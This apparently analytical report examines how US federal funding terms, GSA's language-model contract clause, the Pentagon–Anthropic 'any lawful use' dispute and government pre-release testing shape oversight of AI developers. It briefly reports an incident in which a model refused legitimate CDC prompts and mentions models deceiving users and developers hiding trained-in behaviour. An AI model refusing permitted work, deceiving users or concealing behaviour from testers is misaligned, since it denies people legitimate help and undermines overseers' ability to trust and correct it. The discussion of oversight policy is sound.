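The sanctions are still untested. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements. Agencies had until 17 November to publish guidance, and on 16 November Harvard Medical School was still telling researchers to watch for it. Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary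 from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Even some who want tighter rules feared that its vague wording would confuse researchers, who face a 24-hour deadline and a possible five-year ban.

The policy does not restrict most computational research. Scientists may still use federal money to build AI models that design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation the government has listed as a concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent designed through such work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House is setting up a group to monitor AI developments.

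By 13 July 2027, another biosafety rule will require institutions with NIH funding to buy synthetic genetic material only from companies that follow a national screening policy. Agencies could similarly require grant recipients to buy access only to AI models whose developers have accepted outside testing.

### The Energy Department's manufacturing condition

The Department of Energy has used funding terms to keep the manufacture of new technology in the United States. The Bayh-Dole Act's own manufacturing rule applies only to exclusive licences to use and sell an invention in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Technology Made in China*. But the Act lets an agency change the standard patent terms in "exceptional circumstances". In June 2021 the Department of Energy (2021) determined that the need for secure supply chains qualified, and it authorised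 a stricter manufacturing term for future awards.

Under the new term, companies that use a licensed invention in a product must substantially manufacture that product in the United States unless the department grants a waiver, according to a survey report by AUTM (2022), the association of university licensing staff. AUTM predicted that the term would "dramatically inhibit" the commercial use of inventions. IPWatchdog's *More DOE Bureaucracy Equals Less Innovation* (2023) objected that the term had appeared in funding agreements in late 2020 without consultation and could send even non-exclusive licences to headquarters for review.

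The determination was still on the current list in the Department of Energy's *Determination of Exceptional Circumstances (DECs)*. According to KEI's *Exceptional Circumstances* (2020), agencies have used this power several times, and an appeal does not automatically suspend it. A recipient that ignores the term breaches its funding agreement, so the department can use its ordinary remedies, such as withholding money.

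The power changes only patent rights, so it would not give an agency access to a model. But it shows that an agency can add an unpopular condition to its future awards across a whole field without a new law. The Energy Department could add a testing requirement to its AI awards more simply, as an ordinary award term.

### Why these duties are easier to enforce than march-in

March-in rights also appear in funding agreements, but recipients cannot predict when an agency would use them or what licence it would demand. The cyber clause and the pathogen policy specify before the award what the recipient must report, to whom and by when. The recipient must act without waiting for a petition or a formal finding. If it fails to, the agency can withhold payment, suspend the award or choose someone else next time. Officials take these steps fairly routinely, unlike march-in.

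Most government claims to data rights fail when a product is commercial, but the cyber clause applies to commercial products and services unless the contract is solely for off-the-shelf items. The Defense Department could therefore impose a similar duty on many AI vendors without showing that it had paid for any of their development.

The comparison also works for stolen weights, which are much like other stolen files. It is weaker for dangerous behaviour, because AI has no agreed list of incidents and no universal tests. Laboratories know what a needle injury or an escaped animal looks like, and security assessors have 110 requirements to check. The first AI clauses would therefore probably have to require specific actions, such as keeping logs, running named tests and reporting listed events, although a developer could do all of this and still release a dangerous model.

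AI developers also depend less on federal money than university biology laboratories do, which could close after five years without it. The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 defence agreement is only about 1% of what the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Developers may still face more pressure than their own federal contracts create, because many of their other customers want federal contracts too. Tillipman expects those customers to write duties such as incident reporting and cooperation with audits into their agreements with AI developers, including developers that never sign a government contract.

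## The federal clause for buying language models

Civilian agencies now have a standard contract clause for language models, 552.239-7001, that includes some of these duties. GSA made it mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, after taking comments on two drafts. The clause also affects other agencies that buy through GSA's contracts.

Two memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget shaped the clause. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers federal purchases of AI in general. M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out an executive order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the December guidance requires more documentation and disclosure from AI contractors and tells agencies to revise their purchasing policies. GSA's clause therefore has mixed aims.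 Most of it protects government data, some of it concerns political bias, and a few terms deal with safety.

### How the text changed

GSA proposed the first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March as a term for the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of commercial products and services. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) compares it with the second version, from 17 June. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describe the text now in force.

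| Point | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Schedule contracts in which a contractor supplies or uses AI | All GSA contracts in which a language model processes government data, except for common commercial products and incidental use | Purchases of language models, chatbots, agents and similar tools, but not a contractor's internal use |
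| Government data and custom work | Government owns both | Same, but the company keeps its pre-existing material | Also protects material the company develops independently; custom work apparently as in June |
| Licence to use the model | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes and scope of the contract | Apparently as in June |
| Refusals by the model | Not allowed on the basis of the company's discretionary policies | Ban removed | Apparently as in June |
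| Testing | Government may run its own automated tests at any time | Same, but it must explain findings of bias that it acts on | Government may run automated tests, including for safety |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | Within 7 days | Within 7 days | Within 7 days |
| Notice of violations of the clause | None | Within 72 hours, for any known violation | Within 72 hours, for material violations |
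| Suspension of use | Until the company fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Suppliers | Main contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate terms for four kinds of supplier | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Company's own terms | Clause overrides them | Same | Same, including click-through terms |

The June terms on custom work and the licence probably still apply. Wiley does not list custom work among the definitions that GSA changed in October, and Will reports no change to the licence.

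GSA's June draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors. The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents OpenAI, Microsoft and other software companies, complained that this exemption was narrower than the one in M-25-22. The final clause instead expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, so it applies to the AI that agencies get through upgrades to office software.

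### The licence for any lawful purpose

Suppose an agency bought a chatbot through a reseller, and the developer's usage policy barred customers from using it to profile individuals from their social media posts. The March draft would have given the agency an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and would have overridden the developer's policy wherever the two conflicted. It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the company's "discretionary policies". The agency could therefore have required the chatbot to produce the profiles unless a law forbade them.

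Under the ban on refusals, GSA did not require companies to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a model that had learned in training to decline such requests could presumably have kept declining them. Safeguards around the model, such as filters and standing instructions, were more vulnerable because a company can switch them off for one customer.

This licence was the term in the draft closest to an ordinary data right, and it would have loosened developers' safeguards. But GSA also wanted companies to report changes that weakened a model's guardrails, and it reserved the right to test for safety. The agency apparently wanted models to have safeguards but did not want developers to decide which ones applied to government requests.

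There is a reasonable case for that position. Congress and elected officials normally decide what the government may do, and an agency that builds a service around a model needs to know the service will keep working if the developer changes its policy. A customs officer may have good reason to ask how smugglers hide drugs. But "lawful" is a low standard where the law does not yet address what AI can do. Developers also restrict some uses because their models are unreliable at them, which legal authority does not change.

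GSA dropped both the licence and the ban on refusals in June. Industry had immediately criticised the March draft, and Jenner & Block lists the unlimited licence among the main complaints. The firm had warned that the two terms would cause problems for contractors using commercial AI with built-in content moderation or safety guardrails. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April, postponed the clause and rewrote it. Wiley reports in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA attributed the revisions to the comments. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft appeared soon after the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in a dispute over similar wording.

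The structure of the market probably made the licence hard to keep anyway. A reseller cannot give the government wider rights than it has from the developer. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the major developers sell on standard terms that they do not negotiate. The coalition has an interest in making this claim, since it represents companies that sell commercial products to the government. But if it is right, GSA would have had to choose between the licence and many of its suppliers.

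The June licence covers only the work described in the contract and the model's commercially available features. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower wording. This wording lets developers keep their safeguards but gives an agency little basis for demanding a version with the outer filters switched off, which safety testers might want. Crowell & Moring notes that the June draft also excused contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets.

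### Who owns the logs and the custom model

In both drafts, the government owns whatever its staff put into a model and whatever the model produces for them, including logs. The October text excludes more technical information from these outputs, along with the company's background material and other companies' proprietary data. It also adds a definition covering records that reveal how an agency works or allow inferences about its non-public activities. Will reports that this definition resembles a test that Tillipman, the procurement scholar, proposed at GSA's July hearing.

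Owning the logs would help an agency investigate a failure, provided it could get them. The June draft also required companies to provide a way to export government data, including conversation histories, in a standard format.

The terms on custom work went well beyond the usual licences. Both drafts gave the government ownership of any modification that a company made specifically for it, including a fine-tuned model, while the company kept its base model. The company could not reuse the custom work elsewhere without written permission. If a civilian agency had ordered Tern's engine model on these terms, the agency would have owned the fine-tuned version and Tern would have kept the original. With full fine-tuning, both could have claimed much of the same file.

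The June draft also required tools to help the government move custom work to another service. That requirement would have strengthened the agency's argument for a copy of the fine-tuned weights, although Tern would have cited the exemption for model weights.

The Business Software Alliance objected that companies often build features for many customers at once. Its example was a company that improves fraud detection across its whole product and makes minor adjustments for a government customer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggested that the government instead take unlimited rights in custom work and let the contractor keep using it.

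That suggestion would probably be better for safety. A company that developed a stronger filter against dangerous requests for one agency might need an official's permission before giving it to other customers. Under unlimited rights, the company and the government could both use and share the filter.

Strict control of government data could also make misuse harder to detect. The June draft required companies to prevent their staff from viewing government data in normal operations. The coalition pointed out that GSA had not said whether people could still review conversations for safety or abuse. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to let companies use inputs and outputs for security and abuse prevention. An intruder with a stolen agency account could misuse a model as easily as any customer could, and a developer that cannot look at flagged conversations may not notice. Under the October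 text, companies that provide security, support and maintenance may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. This may allow some monitoring, but how much is unclear.

The drafts also required companies to delete government data and custom work when a contract ended, unless the contracting officer directed otherwise. An agency that might need to study a failure later should export the logs and any custom model before the contract ends.

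### Tests, warnings and the right to stop

Most of the safety terms in the final clause are promises about the company's service and conduct, and they do not depend on who owns the data or what the licence covers.

The clause's most useful provision is the government's right to run automated assessments of a model for safety, as well as for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". Under the March draft, officials could run their own benchmarks at any time on the same system that government staff used, and the company had to provide the tools. Because the clause takes precedence over conflicting terms, a developer's ban on attempts to defeat its safeguards should not stop these tests.

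Data ownership supports testing in one respect. In March GSA treated its benchmarks as government data, which companies could not use to train their models, so a developer that trained its model to pass the tests would have broken the contract. The Business Software Alliance wanted GSA to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones. Companies have difficulty meeting a standard they cannot see, and they could lose a contract over a poor result. But developers can prepare for public tests, which makes the results less informative. The June draft let GSA keep its methods private unless it cited bias as grounds for acting against a company.

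The clause also covers model updates. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to copy its combination of notice of a model change, access to the new model and a chance to test it. The March draft required companies to make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. The standard inspection clauses have no clear equivalent.

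Automated tests can show whether a model gives dangerous answers to the questions GSA thinks to ask, but not how easily someone could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

A company must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens guardrails, increases bias or makes the model less accurate. In the drafts, the seven days started when the company identified the effect, so an agency might use a weakened model for weeks before learning of the change. The duty also applies only to changes, so a serious flaw already present when the agency bought the model would not trigger it.

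The June draft also required notice within 72 hours of "any known non-adherence" to the clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that this would produce many reports of trivial procedural lapses, and GSA limited the duty to material violations. The change seems sensible because officials are more likely to act on a few serious reports.

Both drafts also required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, but they used the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident. The coalition asked GSA to define AI-specific incidents, with criteria suited to the risks of language models. Industry wanted to avoid uncertainty and duplicate reports, but a good definition would also have helped safety. Under the drafts, a company had to report stolen conversation logs, but probably not a model that repeatedly deceived its users. Will's account of the final text includes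 no new definition.

The right to suspend use became broader. Both drafts allowed suspension until the company dealt with performance issues, while the October text allows it "at any time". An official who suspects that a model is dangerous doesn't have to establish what went wrong before stopping government staff from using it. The company can still sell the model to everyone else. If the government terminates an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor may have to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order's value.

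### Political bias

The "unbiased AI principles" drew objections from companies and civil liberties groups. Both drafts required models to be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan, and the March version named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. In June, GSA removed the example but made the duty stricter by requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance rather than only make commercial efforts. The coalition replied that no language model can guarantee truthful answers and that nobody can test objectively for neutrality.

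The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and two other groups also wrote a joint letter objecting to the principles. In October GSA removed most of the language and asked only for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Tillipman's reaction was the source of the headline for *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). Tillipman thought the earlier requirement was unworkable both technically and as a contract term, but noted that GSA was limited in how much it could change because the executive order still applies.

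Some of the worry remains, because contractors must still provide documents about the principles on request. Corynne McSherry of EFF supported testing models for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose models they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT said the final version was better balanced and left less room for political misuse, but thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

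The clause matters for safety because one sentence authorises tests for both safety and ideology, and the government can suspend a model without giving a reason. A developer may find it hard to tell whether officials are worried about dangerous answers or politically unwelcome ones, and may focus on whichever problem seems more likely to lose it the contract.

### Suppliers and open models

Many companies that sell AI to the government did not build the underlying model. The coalition told GSA that these companies have no access to the model's training data or internal workings, and often learn of changes only from the developer's release notes. In March GSA made the main contractor responsible for every AI provider behind its product. The June draft assigned different duties to developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Jenner & Block thought it still left contractors with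 a heavy burden, since some providers might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

The chip maker Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely accepted this. The main contractor now has to pass the clause only to subcontractors that handle government data, and must use its best efforts to vet them.

The new rule suits privacy better than safety. If a cloud company runs a model on its own servers, the developer may never see government data and so may fall outside the clause. Yet the developer is the most likely to know that a new version has weaker safeguards. The main contractor might not notice the change, though if it did, it would still have to report it within seven days.

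Large technology companies also objected that the June draft could exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The October text relaxes the rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose developers publish the weights, code and training data. Models with published weights but private training data do not qualify. The rule slightly favours models that outside testers can examine more thoroughly, although GSA wrote it to deal with foreign influence.

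### Where the clause stops

The clause applies to systems that agencies buy, and developers have usually finished training a model before any agency orders it. One term covers training, requiring contractors to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model for accuracy. But none of the safety terms described here would require a developer to test a model during training, delay a risky release or report dangerous behaviour in a model it has not yet sold.

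The clause is also provisional. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which the agency can withdraw without formal rulemaking. GSA has promised a formal rule with another round of public comment but has not given dates, and on 27 November Zava described the rulemaking as yet to come. Industry may use the comment round to ask for more changes. Palantir had called on GSA to withdraw the June draft, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said in October that parts of the final text could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

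The clause does not apply automatically to existing contracts, but contracting officers may add it. GSA scheduled an update for 6 November to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule.

According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the clause for its government-wide contracts, including that catalogue. The clause does not govern the Defense Department's 2025 agreements with leading AI developers, which are other transactions.

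## Defence agreements and government testing of AI models

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. By March 2026 it was removing Anthropic's models from its systems, because the company would not let the military use them for every lawful purpose. The department relied on its power as a customer. Meanwhile, testers at the Commerce Department were examining unreleased models from leading developers under voluntary agreements. Data rights played almost no part in either case.

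### What outsiders know about the 2025 agreements

Most of the public information is about Anthropic, because the company later sued. Its agreement runs for two years and is meant to integrate AI across the department, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the agreement as an other transaction for a prototype, so the FAR does not supply its terms.

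Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the department also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, which it gets through other companies' platforms. One of these platforms, Palantir's Maven Smart System, runs Claude on classified networks.

OpenAI, Google and xAI have not fought comparable lawsuits, so less has come out about their agreements. Without the full texts, outsiders can't tell whether a company must report dangerous failures, whether the department may share its test results, or what happens in a dispute. The law that governs ordinary contract disputes does not cover other transactions, so each side has only the remedies it negotiated.

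Publishing the agreements might not be enough, because when the military gets a model through Palantir, the terms that matter may be in a commercial contract between Palantir and the developer. The military has good reasons to keep some details secret, but a duty to report failures could probably be public without revealing how the military uses a model.

### The "any lawful use" policy

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy in a memo on 9 January 2026. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, and told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks these constraints include technical safeguards as well as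 contract terms, so a model that refuses a lawful request could be unacceptable even if the contract allows the request.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its policy for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

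These limits were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what the military asked Claude. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores. Unless the model refused, the department could have broken either promise without the company finding out.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply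 Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing six months for the Defense Department and some others to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

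### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that had been negotiated in a few days. The deal allowed "any lawful use" and, for autonomous weapons and surveillance, referred to existing laws and policies instead of adding its own bans.

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted OpenAI. On 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments that bar anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that defence intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement.

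Tillipman doubts that this wording restricts the government much. The ban applies "consistent with applicable laws", and the government interprets those laws first. The word "intentionally" might also exclude from the ban information about Americans that a model gathers while doing something else.

OpenAI responds that its main protection is technical, because it still controls the safety software around its cloud-hosted model. It says staff with security clearances stay involved, and it can update its filters and check for itself whether anyone has crossed its limits. On this account, OpenAI accepted the department's wording but kept more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

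It is unclear what happens if the safety software blocks a lawful request. Altman told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the protection will last only while the department wants OpenAI's models enough to tolerate it.

### The department's case against Anthropic

The department argued that the military has to answer to elected leaders and the law, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of technology the military depends on. The argument has some force even for people who agree with Anthropic's two limits, because another company might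 choose worse ones.

Officials also had more specific worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had expected the department to call it in real time for an exception to a limit, which could be unworkable in combat. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the executive's questioning as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei assured the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

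In court filings, the government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The incident shows how a general safeguard can obstruct legitimate government work, though there is no sign of malice in the court record.

In March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. The department later dropped that claim and said it feared that Anthropic might secretly train future versions to follow its own moral views. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". The later argument is better, because testers might miss behaviour that a developer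 had deliberately hidden. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic said it was refusing a contract term, not threatening to sabotage anything. It had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

Anthropic's technical evidence was strong. Once the company has supplied a model for use on the department's systems, it cannot open, change or shut down that copy. An update is a completely new model, which the department and the cloud companies test before use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic does not supervise the tests. The department therefore already had useful access for evaluating the models, and it did not explain in its records why these tests would miss the hidden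 biases it feared.

The department had also worked under the two limits for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with uses in cyber defence. These actions are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

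### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One went to a federal trial court in California and the other to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that has exclusive authority over cases under the second law.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
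| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September, for the department, 2–1 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
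| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | A chance afterwards was enough |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the department's reasons looked like a pretext, partly because officials had written them up only after Hegseth announced the result. She also found that he had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But she accepted that the department is free to choose its AI suppliers.

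The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

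In September the majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not be expected to use models that are never updated.

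Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

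The two rulings are partly compatible because the laws define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the judges also disagreed about why the department acted, which the different definitions don't explain.

The majority's reading could affect other companies' safety conditions. Almost every developer can influence how its next model behaves. A developer that also insists on a limit the department considers unacceptable may now meet the definition of a supply chain risk, even if it states the limit openly.

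On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

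Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that, for now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with federal agencies and with military contractors, though an agency may still lawfully end a contract. Further appeals could take years in both cases.

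### Who held the leverage

Anthropic's leverage came mainly from the military's dependence on Claude. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic withdrew it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. While Hegseth was calling Anthropic a security risk, he also ordered it to continue its services for up to six months.

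That dependence didn't last, because the department had other suppliers. Vincent reported in September that it was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. The department took about seven months to prepare to replace Claude, whereas the military still cannot maintain the F-35 without its manufacturers after more than two decades. This suggests that AI developers have much less leverage over the government than aircraft makers do.

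The government's leverage came from its power to cut Anthropic off from other customers. Losing an agreement worth up to $200 million would not have hurt Anthropic much, but Hegseth's order threatened its sales to every company that supplies the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

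This frightened customers but did not make Anthropic give in. The government later argued that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company had kept its federal contracts. Lin replied that her injunction had preserved both, so nobody knows how well Anthropic would have withstood the full ban.

The department had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not access, but it depended on Anthropic for the next version. With broader data rights, including possession of the weights and permission to modify them, the department could have kept Claude and retrained it after the two sides fell out. Those rights would not have required Anthropic to supply a better model.

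### How government testers get models

The government's specialist testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Since 2024, CAISI and its predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined. Tillipman reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

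Under these agreements, CAISI can examine a model before any agency has ordered it, even if the government did not pay for its development. Data rights usually do not give testers this access, because an agency gets a licence through a purchase or an award. Testing early lets CAISI find problems while the developer still has time to fix them.

The number of assessments shows that the arrangement works in practice, but not how thorough the tests are or whether any developer delayed or changed a model because of the results. Forty brief rounds of questions would reveal much less than a few long studies using the weights. Because the agreements are voluntary, the developer that most needs testing could decline.

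CAISI also helps federal buyers. In March 2026 it agreed to support testing for GSA's USAi platform. Its support could help any agency that has the right to test a model but has nobody qualified to do it.

### The June 2026 order

In early June President Trump signed an executive order that added a second route for testing. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as asking companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. More precisely, according to Tillipman, a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases a model to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these organisations, which get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

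The process works roughly like this:

1. Officials develop classified tests of what a model can do.
2. A developer may ask whether its model reaches the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
4. If the model is covered, the developer may offer the government early access.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House shortened this period after technology leaders objected, and cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. The final order states that its section on testing does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. OpenAI promised to take part within days, and Anthropic called the order "an important step".

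The order emphasises security, especially what a model could do in a cyberattack. It gives the government an early look at dangerous capabilities, but no new right to be told about failures after release and no power to delay a release. The 30 days may also be too short to find problems that appear only after long use.

Officials have carried out the order largely in secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the detailed framework was final. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House still had not released it. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders could not establish which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.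 Such a restriction could matter to testing institutes in other countries.

CAISI's work has also become less visible to the public. A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing information about its assessments while the government put the order into effect. Tillipman says the testing continued. The government may now know more about frontier models than it did in May.

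### Whether contracts can govern AI

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that contracts are a poor way to settle issues such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract binds only its parties, and they can change it without public debate. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote a term on surveillance within days, and Altman announced the change on social media.

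Enforcement also comes too late. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that thinks the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. It may be able to end the agreement, but only after the government has used the model in the disputed way. If Congress wants to forbid a use of AI, a law would be more reliable than a supplier's terms.

Yet Tillipman also thinks contracts could make the June order's voluntary testing compulsory in practice. An agency might first give higher marks to bidders whose models have been through the testing. Competitors would then take part to avoid losing contracts, and the agency could later require it of every bidder. Contractors could pass the requirement on to the developers that supply them, as Tillipman expects them to do with incident reporting.

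Government guidance has become a requirement for contractors before. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, began as White House guidance and became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and Congress eventually wrote it into law. The Energy Department has already turned guidance on political bias into an AI contract clause that applies to subcontractors at every level. Under another presidential memorandum, issued within days of the June order, defence and intelligence agencies must end contracts, where lawful, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies.

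This remains a prediction for testing, and buying power may not be the main reason developers cooperate. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company and welcomed the June order, even though the Defense Department was trying to exclude the company. Anthropic may have wanted to win back government business, but it also has a long record of calling for AI safety measures. Developers have another motive, since voluntary testing gives them a good argument against compulsory testing.

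Others see procurement as a legitimate way to govern. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, wants states to adopt standard AI clauses. Thayer defends a different use of buying power, which is to insist on government control over technology the government depends on. The D.C. Circuit majority likewise thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job. On this view, contracts keep decisions with officials who answer to voters and can act much faster than Congress.

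Tillipman's objections apply less to standard clauses than to private deals. GSA rewrote its language model clause after public comment, and the cyber-reporting clause sets one published deadline for every contractor it covers. Clauses like these can impose clear duties on suppliers, but they are much less suitable for restraining the government, which writes the terms, interprets them and can punish a supplier that objects.

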